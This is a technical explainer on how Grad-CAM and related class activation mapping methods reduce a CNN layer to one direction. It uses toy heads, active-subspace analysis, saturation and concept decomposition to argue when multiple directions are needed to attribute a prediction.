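# One direction or several: attributing a CNN's prediction to multiple directions in a deep layer

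## How Grad-CAM reduces a layer to one direction

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a method for explaining the predictions of convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common type of image classifier. For a given image and class, it produces a heatmap whose bright regions are meant to be those that raised the network's score for that class. The method dates from 2016, and Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026) still list it as a standard baseline for the newer, related method they propose in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*.

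Grad-CAM works on a deep layer of the network, where hundreds of numbers describe each region of the image. It combines those numbers into one per region, using the same weights everywhere, which amounts to projecting the layer onto a single direction. The resulting heatmap is easy to read but discards most of what the layer computed. Whether that direction accounts for the network's score is a separate question from whether it keeps the different reasons for the score separate, because a heatmap can account for the entire score and still mix the reasons together.

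### The numbers inside a deep layer

A CNN passes an image through a stack of layers, many of them convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. The layer slides each filter across its input, and at every position it multiplies the filter's weights with the values underneath and adds up the products. For a grayscale image ξ and a filter F of m by m weights, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, write the output at location (i,j) as

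Σ_pq ξ(i+p−1, j+q−1) · F(p,q), with p and q running from 1 to m.

The network then typically applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For each filter, this produces a grid of non-negative values called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Each filter and its feature map make up one channel of the layer.

Deep layers have coarse grids and many channels. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) used networks whose last convolutional layer had 1024 channels, each with a feature map of 14 by 14 locations. A feature map shows where one pattern occurs. The values of all the channels at one location (i, j) form the activation vector a_ij, here a list of 1024 numbers, which records how strongly each pattern is present there.

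The head is everything between the chosen layer and the output. It uses all the activation vectors to compute one score per class, the logit, which a softmax function then converts into a probability. The head of VGG-16, an older network that appears in many of these experiments, has three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. Many later networks average each feature map and apply one linear layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the single linear layer a dominant approach since ResNet.

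The last quantity Grad-CAM needs is the gradient of the logit with respect to each activation, which is the rate at which the logit changes when that activation changes slightly. If the gradient is 0.5, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.005. One backward pass through the head computes this rate for every channel at every location.

### From gradients to a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build the heatmap as follows. Write y for the logit of the class, A^k_ij for the value of channel k at location (i,j), and Z for the number of locations. Start with the gradients ∂y/∂A^k_ij. For each channel, average them over all locations to get a weight:

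α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij

Then multiply every feature map by its weight, add the maps together, and apply a ReLU to the sum:

L_ij = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A^k_ij )

The result L is a coarse grid the same size as the feature maps. Software stretches it to the size of the image, rescales its values and overlays it on the image in colour.

The ReLU at the end discards locations where the weighted sum is negative, on the reasoning that these probably belong to other classes. It matters a great deal in practice. When Selvaraju and colleagues left it out, the share of ImageNet validation images on which the method failed to localise the object rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. (ImageNet is the large photo collection on which most of these networks train.)

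Now look at the sum inside the ReLU. At a fixed location it multiplies each entry of the activation vector by the matching entry of α and adds up the results, which is the dot product of two vectors. So the whole heatmap is

L_ij = ReLU( α·a_ij )

and Grad-CAM amounts to projecting every activation vector onto the direction α. Strictly, the dot product is the length of the projection times the length of α, but the length of α is the same at all locations and the rescaling removes it.

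What a projection drops is easy to state. Any activation vector splits into a part along α and a remainder r at right angles to it:

a = (α·a / ‖α‖²) α + r, where α·r = 0

Taking the dot product with α removes the remainder r, however large it is. With 1024 channels, r can vary in 1023 independent ways without changing the heatmap.

Suppose a layer has two channels, one that responds to a dog's ears and one that responds to its snout, and α = (1, 1). A location with activation vector (3, 1) is mostly ear, and one with (1, 3) is mostly snout. Both get the value 4, and therefore the same colour, because their difference, (2, −2), is perpendicular to α. If instead α = (1, −1), the first channel counts for the class and the second against it. A location with strong evidence on both sides, (2, 2), then gets the value 0, the same as a patch of empty sky with (0, 0).

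Whether this loss is a problem depends on the head. If the head responds to activations only through their projection onto α, the remainder r doesn't affect the logit, so the heatmap omits nothing that the score depends on, though it still doesn't show the difference between ear and snout.

### When the map adds up to the logit

There is one common architecture in which all of this can be worked out exactly, and it is the one where the method began. Zhou and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the CVPR conference in 2016, introduced class activation mapping, or CAM, for networks in which global average pooling (replacing each feature map by its mean) feeds a single linear layer. In such a network the logit is

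y = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij + b

where w_k is the trained weight that links channel k to the class and b is a constant, the bias. Both sums are finite, so their order can be swapped:

y − b = Σ_ij (1/Z) Σ_k w_k A^k_ij = Σ_ij (1/Z) w·a_ij

The logit minus its bias is a sum of one term per location. CAM draws those terms as a heatmap.

Grad-CAM gives the same direction as CAM, the vector of class weights, up to a constant factor. The derivative of the logit with respect to A^k_ij is w_k/Z at every location, so averaging over locations gives α_k = w_k/Z. Before the ReLU, the map's values α·a_ij therefore sum to exactly y − b. Selvaraju and colleagues prove in an appendix that α is proportional to w, and present Grad-CAM as a generalisation of CAM for that reason. The factor 1/Z comes from writing the pooling as a mean. Zhou and colleagues write it as a sum and set the bias to zero, in which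 case α equals w and the map sums to the logit itself.

The final ReLU sets negative contributions to zero, so the displayed heatmap can add up to more than the logit minus its bias. If three locations contribute 5, 2 and −3, the logit minus its bias is 4, but the heatmap adds up to 7. Reading the map as an account of the score requires the version before the ReLU, which people rarely look at.

CAM required a head that most networks of the time lacked. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers and fine-tune the rest, which raised VGG's classification error from 31.2% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM needs only gradients, so it runs on a network without modification. The two methods perform about equally on the ImageNet localisation test, which compares a box drawn around the bright region with an annotated one. For VGG-16, Selvaraju and colleagues report an error of 56.51% for Grad-CAM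 and 57.20% for CAM when only the top prediction counts, and 46.41% and 45.14% when any of the top five may be right.

These results show that one direction is often enough to locate the object. Drawing a bounding box takes only one number per location, so the results don't test whether one direction separates the different reasons for a prediction.

### Other weights, same construction

A large literature has grown up around improving Grad-CAM, and most of it keeps the projection. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on methods of this type. They give the common form as a weighted sum of feature maps followed by a function such as ReLU, and name the estimation of the weights as one of the main things in which the papers differ. The best-known variants, in the common notation that Taimeskhanov and colleagues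 set up, compare like this:

| Method | Weight of channel k |
|---|---|
| CAM | Trained weight between the pooled channel and the class |
| Grad-CAM | Mean gradient over all locations |
| Grad-CAM++ | Mean of the positive gradients, each rescaled using second and third derivatives |
| XGrad-CAM | Mean gradient, with more weight on locations where the channel is active |
| Score-CAM | Change in the class score after masking the image with feature map k, put through a softmax over channels |
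| Ablation-CAM | Relative drop in the class score after setting feature map k to zero |

Every row gives one number per channel, and these numbers form one vector for the image and class. The vectors have different properties.

XGrad-CAM, introduced by Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, starts from an identity for CNNs with ReLUs. At any layer, the class score equals the sum of all activations times their gradients, plus a term that collects the biases. Fu and colleagues supply code that checks this numerically. They choose each channel's weight so that multiplying it by the channel's total activation gives that channel's share of the sum (up to a constant factor in some versions of the formula). The XGrad-CAM map, before its ReLU, therefore has the right total even when the head is far from linear. The method guarantees only the total, because it spreads each channel's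 share over locations in proportion to activation, regardless of how the gradient varies between them.

Score-CAM (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) runs the network on masked copies of the image instead of using gradients. In the common notation, its weights come from a softmax, so they are all positive. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that the map can therefore never go below zero and the final ReLU has no effect. A direction with only positive weights cannot represent a channel that counts against the class. The same is true of Opti-CAM, which searches for the positive weights whose heatmap, used as a mask on the image, gives the highest class score.

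Ablation-CAM differs from Grad-CAM even for the simple pooled head. Setting feature map k to zero lowers the logit by w_k times the mean of that map, so a channel's weight depends on both w_k and how active the channel is in the image. Activation therefore affects the heatmap twice, through the weight and through the map itself.

The choice of direction has only a small effect on the usual localisation benchmark, at least for the small changes that Selvaraju and colleagues tried. Taking the maximum gradient per channel instead of the mean raised the localisation error from 59.65% to 59.96%, while taking absolute values of the gradients lowered it to 58.19%. They add that the maps with absolute values looked a bit worse, and that the test is a weak measure of how well maps distinguish classes because most ImageNet images contain only one class.

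A few methods don't reduce the layer to one class-specific direction. HiResCAM and LayerCAM weight each channel separately at each location. Eigen-CAM keeps a single direction but computes it from the feature maps alone, so it doesn't depend on the class.

### Several objects are not several directions

The example that motivates Grad-CAM++ shows why it isn't a step towards multiple directions. It sounds more like one than the other variants do, because its purpose is to cover several instances of an object in one image.

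*Grad-CAM++* (2017) gives an example with a feature grid of 80 locations and three feature maps, each responding to a different occurrence of the object. The occurrences cover 15, 4 and 2 locations. Where a map is active, its value and gradient are both 1, and elsewhere the gradient is 0. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, so the maps get weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The largest occurrence is therefore more than seven times as bright in the heatmap as the smallest, only because it covers more locations, and the small ones become hard to see. Grad-CAM++ multiplies each location's gradient by its own coefficient, chosen so that the three maps get equal weight.

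This improves coverage, but the method sums the location-wise coefficients within each channel before applying them to the feature maps. Each channel therefore again gets one weight, and the weights still define a single direction. In this example, the direction turns from (15, 4, 2) to (1, 1, 1), an angle of about 39 degrees. The three occurrences, whose activation vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), now all get the same value, whereas the Grad-CAM map gave them different brightnesses. This makes it even harder to see from the map that three different channels were active.

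An image may need fewer directions than it has objects, or more. Five identical dogs produce five clusters of nearly identical activation vectors, so a single α highlights all of them. One dog with a visible snout and ears may need two directions to show what the network detected. Plain Grad-CAM can already cover many instances. In an image-captioning experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues report a map that highlights every kite and every person in the scene, despite their small size. The kites and people contributed to the caption for different reasons, but the map shows them in the same colours.

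### Three meanings of "single"

The claim that Grad-CAM uses "a single direction" can mean three different things, and switching between them leads to faulty arguments about the method.

**Grad-CAM uses one direction for all locations of an image**, because it averages the gradients over the grid before using them. With a pooled linear head, the averaging changes nothing, because the gradients are already the same at every location. But a head with fully connected layers can treat the same activation differently in the top left corner and the bottom right, and the averaged gradient, α, then doesn't reflect that difference. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe α as a "partial linearization" of the head.

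CAM projects every image of a class onto the same direction, because the class weights are fixed once training ends. Grad-CAM on a network like VGG-16 also uses one direction per image, but that direction may differ between images of the same class. For a small CNN with fully connected ReLU layers, Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a closed formula for α that multiplies the weights along each path from the feature map to the logit, then sums these products over the paths whose units are all switched on. Different photographs switch on different units, so α can change from one image of a dog to the next.

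**One direction for all reasons behind a score.** Grad-CAM combines all the evidence for a score into one direction, even when the network has a pooled linear head. Zhou and colleagues describe their map as a weighted sum of the presence of visual patterns, and the individual terms cannot be recovered from the sum alone. Selvaraju and colleagues give an example from visual question answering, where a network answers questions about a picture. The picture shows a fire hydrant, and the question is what colour it is. The map for "red" covers the red lower part, the map for "yellow" covers the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covers the whole hydrant. Someone who saw only the last map could not tell that it combines two pieces of evidence. The two can be separated here only because each has its own answer, whereas an ordinary classifier has no separate outputs for a dog's ears and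 snout.

HiResCAM uses location-specific weights, so it is not restricted to one direction per image. But it still adds all channels into one map, so it still mixes different reasons for the prediction. A method could instead use the same few directions at every location and draw a separate map for each.

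## When one direction is enough and when it is not

How much Grad-CAM loses by using a single direction depends on the head. Four toy heads, small enough to work out by hand, cover the main possibilities. Each takes as input a layer with one or two channels and one or two locations. h₁ and h₂ are the channel values.

With a linear head, one direction is enough to account for the score, and more are needed only if the map has to separate the reasons for the prediction. If the head switches between channels, accounting for the score across a class already takes more than one direction. Grad-CAM fails when gradients cancel between locations or vanish because the logit has saturated, even though one direction would be enough.

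### A linear head

Suppose a layer has two locations and two channels, and the head sums both channels at both locations. Every gradient is 1, so the direction is α = (1, 1). If the activation vector is (4, 0) at the left location and (0, 4) at the right, Grad-CAM gives each location a heat of 4. The two heats add up to the logit, 8, so this one direction accounts for the whole score.

The map is entangled, though, so it doesn't show how much each channel contributed. Suppose channel 1 responds to ears and channel 2 to snouts. A second image, with (0, 4) at both locations, gets the same heatmap and the same logit as the first. Deleting channel 1 lowers the first image's logit to 4 but leaves the second's at 8. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the two heatmaps. A separate component map for each channel would have revealed it, because the second image's ear map is blank.

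### A head that switches between channels

Now let the layer have one location and the logit be max(h₁, h₂). A class might work this way if it comes in two forms, such as clocks with a dial and clocks with digits, and either form is enough for a high logit.

When the logit is the maximum of two channels, an image with activations (4, 1) has logit 4 and gradient (1, 0), because only the larger channel affects the logit. An image with activations (1, 4) also has logit 4, but its gradient is (0, 1). Grad-CAM computes a new direction for each image and gets a heat of 4 both times, which matches the logit.

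One fixed direction can fit these two images, but not the whole class. The direction (0.8, 0.8) gives both images the correct logit of 4, but it also gives 4 for an image with activations (2.5, 2.5), whose logit is only 2.5. No other single direction fits the whole class either, because the logit depends only on h₁ where h₁ is larger and only on h₂ where h₂ is larger. The direction would therefore have to point along (1, 0) in the first region and along (0, 1) in the second.

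Even on one image, the gradient doesn't fully describe how the channels affect the logit. For (4, 1), Grad-CAM attributes all 4 points to channel 1, but deleting that channel lowers the logit by only 3, because the logit then comes from channel 2, which has a value of 1.

### The subspace that determines the logit

A subspace determines the logit if any two images whose activation vectors have the same projections onto it at every location also have the same logit. **The class's relevant subspace at a layer is the smallest subspace that determines the logit.** It is the line along (1, 1) for the linear head and the whole plane for the maximum.

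Statisticians have studied the same structure for decades under the name of multi-index models. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, define one as a function that depends on its input x only through a few linear combinations:

f(x) = φ(Lx)

Here x has d entries, L is a matrix with r rows, usually far fewer than d, and φ, the link function, can be any function of r numbers. When r = 1, this is called a single-index model. The linear head is an example, with φ(z) = z, while the maximum needs r = 2. The definition only makes sense if "the smallest subspace" is unique. Bruna and Hsu give a sufficient condition for this, that the possible inputs form an open and convex set. The activations of real photographs are not guaranteed to form such a set, so uniqueness is an assumption for a trained network.

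We can use gradients to find the subspace, since the logit can't change along a direction in which its gradient is always zero. The simplest method is to average the gradient over many inputs and use the resulting direction. Bruna and Hsu show how this can fail even for a single-index model. If φ(z) = z² and z follows a standard normal distribution, the positive and negative values of the derivative 2z cancel, so the average gradient is zero even though the function depends on z.

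Squaring before averaging removes the cancellation. Write g for the gradient of the logit with respect to the activation vector at one location. Its outer product g gᵀ is a square table whose entry in row k and column l is the product of the k-th and l-th entries of g. The average gradient outer product is

C = E[g gᵀ]

where the average runs over images and, for a convolutional layer, over locations too. For a direction w of length 1, the number wᵀCw equals E[(g·w)²], the mean squared rate at which the logit changes along w. Positive and negative slopes both add to it. For φ(z) = z², it comes to E[4z²] = 4.

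In *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013) use this matrix, C, as the basis of a method for engineering models. They compute its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions that C only stretches, and its eigenvalues, the amounts of stretching. Each eigenvalue equals the mean squared slope along its eigenvector. They prove that if some eigenvalues are zero, any two inputs with the same projection onto the remaining eigenvectors give the same output. The eigenvectors with large eigenvalues span what they call the active subspace.

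One example is f(x₁, x₂) = exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂). Changing one input at a time only ranks x₁ above x₂. The gradient always points along (0.7, 0.3), so C has only one non-zero eigenvalue, which shows that f depends on a single combination of the inputs. For such a function, one gradient evaluation is enough to find the direction.

For the maximum head, suppose half the images of the class look like (4, 1) and half like (1, 4). Then

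C = ½ · [1 0; 0 0] + ½ · [0 0; 0 1] = [½ 0; 0 ½]

with semicolons separating the rows. Both eigenvalues are ½, so the relevant subspace has two dimensions. Averaging the gradients first and taking the outer product afterwards would give [¼ ¼; ¼ ¼], whose eigenvalues are ½ and 0, and would wrongly suggest that the line along (1, 1) is enough. If nine images in ten had dials, the eigenvalues of C would be 0.9 and 0.1. The subspace would still be the whole plane, but anyone who dropped the small eigenvalue would lose the digital clocks.

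In practice, one estimates C from a sample of M gradients. The estimate can't have more than M non-zero eigenvalues, and Constantine and colleagues point out that a full-rank matrix for m variables needs at least m gradients. A layer with 1024 channels therefore needs at least 1024 gradients. They also warn that if a function varies only in a small part of its domain, the sample may miss the directions that matter there. For example, the estimate could miss directions that matter only for a rare variant of a class.

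In practice, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so we have to choose how many directions to keep. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) recommends keeping those whose eigenvalues lie above the largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues, because a large gap also means that a sample can estimate the subspace accurately. Some functions have no gap, such as f(x) = ‖x‖² with inputs spread evenly in all directions, where all the eigenvalues are equal.

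Explaining a network is easier than the statisticians' version of the problem in one respect, because a backward pass gives the exact gradient of a trained classifier. Statisticians have only data and must estimate the gradient of an unknown function, which makes convergence slow or requires strict assumptions. *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* (2023) smooths the gradients first and achieves an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples, for a broad class of input distributions. With a trained classifier, it is still uncertain whether the sampled images are representative and how many directions to keep.

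### Rank one does not mean one reason

It is tempting to read the rank of C, the number of its non-zero eigenvalues, as the number of reasons behind a class. The linear head shows why this is a mistake. All its gradients are (1, 1), so

C = [1 1; 1 1]

with eigenvalues 2 and 0. The rank is one, although the network uses ears and snouts.

The same holds for any network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer. For each class, the gradient at the last convolutional layer is the same for every image and location, so C has rank one. This follows from the architecture and would be true even with random weights, so the rank gives no information about what the network learned. If C is computed one block earlier, the head includes nonlinear layers, and the rank can be higher for the same network and class. A count of directions therefore means little unless the layer is named.

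A rank above one doesn't identify the reasons either. Suppose half the images have the gradient (1, 0) and half have (0.6, 0.8), as could happen with the logit max(h₁, 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂). Then

C = [0.68 0.24; 0.24 0.32]

The eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, and the eigenvectors point along (2, 1) and (1, −2). The head uses neither direction for any image. Eigenvectors have to be perpendicular, and the two gradients aren't. When the eigenvalues are equal, as for the plain maximum, the eigenvectors aren't unique, and (1, 1) with (1, −1) is as valid a pair as (1, 0) with (0, 1).

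The count can also be too high. A logit equal to ‖a‖² responds to every direction in the layer but measures only the overall strength of the activation. So we can use C to find the subspace that accounts for the score, but we need another criterion to separate the reasons within it.

### Gradients that differ between locations

Cancellation also happens within a single image. For example, a channel might have an activation of 2 at two locations, with gradients of +1 and −1. The channel could respond to a blue texture that counts towards "airliner" in the upper half of the picture and against it in the lower half. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to α = 0 and produces a blank map, whereas multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives +2 and −2.

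Leaving out any bias, the logit is 2 − 2 = 0, so the blank map has the right total only by coincidence. If the activations change to 5 and 1, the logit rises to 4, but the Grad-CAM map stays blank. Grad-CAM loses the information when it averages over locations. A lack of directions can't be the cause, because there is only one channel, and C registers it, since the average of the squared gradients is 1.

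Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, fix this by leaving out the averaging. Write a_ij for the activation vector at location (i, j), and g_ij for the gradient there. HiResCAM then computes

L_ij = g_ij · a_ij

where Grad-CAM computes α·a_ij. Each location gets its own direction. As in Grad-CAM, a final ReLU removes the negative values for display.

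They prove that the map is faithful for CNNs in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer directly. Such a head has a separate weight for every channel at every location, so the logit is

y = Σ_ij w_ij · a_ij + b

The gradient at location (i, j) is then w_ij, and L_ij = w_ij · a_ij is the term that this location adds to the logit. Before the ReLU, the map's values sum to y − b. Grad-CAM replaces every w_ij with the average over locations, so its map may not sum to y − b.

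Draelos and Carin acknowledge that the proof doesn't apply to networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. They also note that standard ResNets and DenseNets use average pooling before the linear layer. This makes all the w_ij equal, so HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM produce the same map. To compare the methods, they had to modify a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to avoid the pooling.

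They trained both on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlines for 20 object classes, and tested on 1,449 images. Grad-CAM's mean distance from the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both on the ResNet. HiResCAM's distance was 0, which follows from the proof because the true contributions are the terms that HiResCAM plots. The experiment adds evidence that the weights in trained networks of this type vary enough between locations to change the map.

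Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the object outlines more than HiResCAM's did, averaging 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet. Draelos and Carin also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of ResNet maps and collected 3,750 answers. For 18 of the 20 classes, workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be more focused on the object. I think Draelos and Carin are right that a classifier may rely on the rails to recognise a train, and that a faithful map should then highlight the rails. Overlap with the object therefore doesn't show whether a map is faithful. In chest CT scans, by contrast, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung findings, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

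LayerCAM also uses one direction per location, for a different purpose. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, wanted finer maps than the coarse grid of the last layer allows, which means working at shallower layers. Their method sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying:

L_ij = ReLU( Σ_k ReLU(g^k_ij) · A^k_ij )

Because of the inner ReLU, LayerCAM's map does not add up to the logit, even where HiResCAM's does. Under a linear head, a location with activations (3, 5) and gradients (1, −1) contributes −2 to the logit, which is the value HiResCAM gives it. LayerCAM gives it 3, a positive value for a location that lowers the score.

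At shallow layers it still beats Grad-CAM by a wide margin. In *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) kept the half of the pixels with the highest heatmap values in each of 2,000 ImageNet images, blurred the rest and measured the average percentage drop in VGG-16's probability for the class, where lower is better.

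| Layer of VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth pooling layer | 44.53 | 24.25 |
| Third pooling layer | 72.89 | 27.32 |
| Second pooling layer | 83.80 | 30.76 |

Qiu and colleagues say Grad-CAM collapses in shallow layers because feature maps there respond both to the target and to other things in the image, and one weight per channel can't separate them. Gradients become noisy as they pass back through many layers, which makes LayerCAM worse too, though more slowly.

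Their own method, however, uses one direction for all locations at the last convolutional layer, given by Grad-CAM's channel weights, and then passes the resulting relevance back through the network to the shallower layers. Its drops are 18.69, 19.55 and 19.65, better than LayerCAM's at all three layers. The method's inventors reported these results themselves, but the results suggest that using one direction does little harm at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and a great deal of harm in shallower layers.

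In a comparison at the last layer, using one direction per location gave better infidelity scores but not better insertion scores. *Expected Grad-CAM* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024) tested ten methods on 5,000 ImageNet images. The insertion test reveals parts of the image in order of heat and measures how quickly the network's confidence recovers, so higher is better. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM scored 0.60, and HiResCAM and LayerCAM both scored 0.57. On AlexNet, they scored 0.50, 0.49 and 0.47 respectively. This doesn't contradict Draelos and Carin, because none of the networks has the type of head for which HiResCAM's proof adds anything. Infidelity measures how badly a map predicts the change in the score when the image changes, so lower is better. On VGG-16, HiResCAM scored 5.73 and LayerCAM 7.22, against 8.12 for Grad-CAM.

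On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both scored 0.86, as expected, because their maps are identical for a pooled linear head. But when Buono and colleagues measured infidelity on the same architecture with CIFAR-10 images and a different scale, Grad-CAM scored 94.2 and HiResCAM 77.6. If both methods ran on the last block, that gap can only come from the implementation or random sampling, which is a reason to treat the gains on VGG-16 with caution.

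HiResCAM and LayerCAM do not separate the reasons for a prediction either. For the linear head with (4, 0) and (0, 4), both give 4 and 4, the same as Grad-CAM.

### Saturation

All the methods so far start from the gradient at the image. Suppose the logit is min(1, h₁ + h₂), which rises with the sum of the two channels up to a maximum of 1. For an image with activations (1, 1), the sum is 2, which is above the maximum, so a small change in either channel does not change the logit and both gradients are zero. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and LayerCAM therefore all produce a blank map, even though the logit of 1 comes from the two channels.

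When the logit is min(1, s) and s = 2, every gradient direction is the zero vector, so using more of them doesn't help. Under XGrad-CAM's identity, the score equals the activations times their gradients, plus a term for the biases. If we write min(1, s) as 1 − ReLU(1 − s), the ReLU is off at s = 2, so the whole logit comes from the constant 1, a bias that no heatmap displays.

The relevant subspace is the line along (1, 1), since the logit depends only on the sum. The average gradient outer product C is zero over saturated images, so it misses this direction. If one image in ten lies below the ceiling, where the gradient is (1, 1), then C = [0.1 0.1; 0.1 0.1], with eigenvalues 0.2 and 0, and the eigenvector for 0.2 lies along (1, 1). Averaging over varied images can therefore reveal a direction that the gradient at one saturated image can't, but it still doesn't divide up that image's score.

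Dividing the logit among the channels requires comparing the image with a state in which the evidence is absent. Path-based methods such as integrated gradients move from a baseline to the input in small steps and average the gradients along the way. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 1) for the first half and zero for the second, so the average is (½, ½). Multiplying this average by the activations gives each channel ½, and these shares add up to the logit.

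Deleting channels also works, but only if we consider them together. Deleting either channel alone leaves the logit at min(1, 1) = 1, so Ablation-CAM, which deletes one feature map at a time, would give both a weight of zero. Deleting both takes the logit to 0. Averaging each channel's effect over the two orders of deletion credits each with ½, which matches the path result.

Buono and colleagues looked for saturation in real networks. They took 25 ImageNet images, scaled the pixel values by factors between 0 and 1, and followed the outputs of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. The logits flattened out at very small factors. The activations at the layer that Grad-CAM uses also settled, though later. Their remedy, Expected Grad-CAM, keeps Grad-CAM's construction but replaces its gradients with averages along paths:

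α_k = mean over (i, j) of E[ κ · Δ_ij · ∂y/∂A^k_ij ]

The derivative is evaluated at an intermediate image x′ + t(x − x′), where x is the image to explain, x′ is a random baseline from a reference set and t is a random number between 0 and 1. Δ_ij is the layer's response to the difference between x and x′, and κ is a smoothing term. The baseline is random because a fixed one, such as a black image, underrates features that resemble it.

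Expected Grad-CAM scored higher than Grad-CAM on the insertion test, with 0.65 against 0.60 on VGG-16, 0.52 against 0.50 on AlexNet, and 0.87 against 0.86 on ResNet-50, but it took about 19 times as long to run. Integrated Grad-CAM, an earlier method with a fixed baseline, scored 0.01 higher than Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and AlexNet and the same on ResNet-50.

The small gain on ResNet-50 is expected because its logit is a linear function of the last feature maps, so the gradient at that layer is the same for every image and can't saturate. The flattening that Buono and colleagues measured in ResNet-50 must happen between the pixels and the last layer, where it doesn't affect Grad-CAM's weights. Any improvement must therefore come from the other factors in the formula. The gains were somewhat larger on VGG-16 and AlexNet, whose nonlinear heads can saturate. It is hard to say how much of those gains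 comes from correcting saturation and how much from smoothing, because the method does both at once. In 2026, Eshghi and colleagues still listed saturation among the recurring gaps of gradient-based explanations for CNNs.

Like Grad-CAM, Expected Grad-CAM produces one weight per channel and one map. For the toy head with a ceiling, averaging along the path recovers the direction (½, ½), which accounts for the full logit of 1. The map still adds the two channels together, so it remains entangled.

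## Splitting the class direction into concept directions

One way to separate the concepts in a heatmap is to split its direction into parts. With a pooled linear head, the logit is the dot product of the pooled features and the class weights w. If w can be written as a sum of named directions, such as "hedge" and "sofa", each direction gets its own component map, and by linearity the maps add up to the original heatmap. However, it is difficult to find directions that actually match their named concepts.

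### Interpretable Basis Decomposition

In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) start with Broden, a collection of photographs with objects and parts outlined pixel by pixel. They drop concepts with fewer than 10 images, which leaves 660 concepts in about 30,000 images. They shrink each outline to the grid of the last convolutional layer, so that every location has a label for every concept. Then they train a logistic classifier for each concept to predict from the activation vector at a location whether the concept is there. The classifier's weights, centred and scaled to length 1, become the concept vector q_i. The classifiers' mean average precision, a measure of detection quality with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.625 on AlexNet to 0.804 on ResNet-50.

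Next they write the class weights as

w = s₁q₁ + … + s_n q_n + r

where r is the residual, the part of w that the concepts don't cover. They choose the coefficients s_i by least squares, which makes r as short as possible, but allow only positive coefficients, because "not a sofa" is harder to understand than "sofa". To keep the list short, they add concepts one at a time, always taking the one that shortens the residual most and refitting all the coefficients.

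The same split then applies to the score. If a is the average of the activation vectors over all locations,

y − b = Σ_i s_i q_i·a + r·a

Take w = (3, 2, 1) with the concept vectors q₁ = (1, 0, 0) and q₂ = (0, 1, 0). The coefficients are 3 and 2, and the residual is r = (0, 0, 1). For an image with a = (2, 1, 4), the concepts contribute 6 and 2 and the residual contributes 4, which makes 12, the same as w·a. If the image has two locations with activation vectors (4, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 6), the component maps are:

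| Map | Left | Right | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Concept 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Residual | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| CAM (the sum) | 14 | 10 | 12 |

CAM shows two locations of similar importance. The component maps show that they matter for different reasons, and that most of the right-hand location's importance is not attributed to any named concept. The residual r makes up only 1/14 of the squared length of w but contributes a third of the score, because this image activates the third channel strongly. The residual's share of the score therefore has to be computed for each image.

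For networks with several layers after the last convolution, Zhou and colleagues split the Grad-CAM direction α instead of w. Because α can change from image to image, the list of concepts can too.

They applied the method to AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet and on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. In one image classified as a topiary garden, "hedge" contributed 21.0% of the score, "palm" 7.6% and "tail" 6.6%. Four other concepts contributed smaller shares, and the residual was 46.0%. In a living room, "wall" contributed 24.8%, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.25%, and the residual was 40.2%. Some results look like errors in the network's reasoning. For example, VGG-16 correctly recognised a crosswalk, but the "airplane" concept contributed to the prediction. A single heatmap could not have revealed this, but whether "airplane" is the right name depends on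 the accuracy of the concept classifier, since an airplane detector that partly responds to tarmac would give the same result.

Those two residuals are smaller than usual. For ResNet-50 on scenes, the mean was 65.9%, so most of the explanation was not assigned to any named concept. Zhou and colleagues report this as a limitation. They add that a larger dictionary might not bring the residual to zero, since a network may use features that match no human concept. The residual also contains evidence against the class. If w = (3, −2) and the dictionary has a perfect concept vector for the second channel, (0, 1), the rule against negative coefficients excludes that vector, and the second channel's contribution ends up in r.

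The terms would add up to the logit even if the directions were random, because r absorbs whatever the directions miss. The sum is therefore no evidence that the concepts are right.

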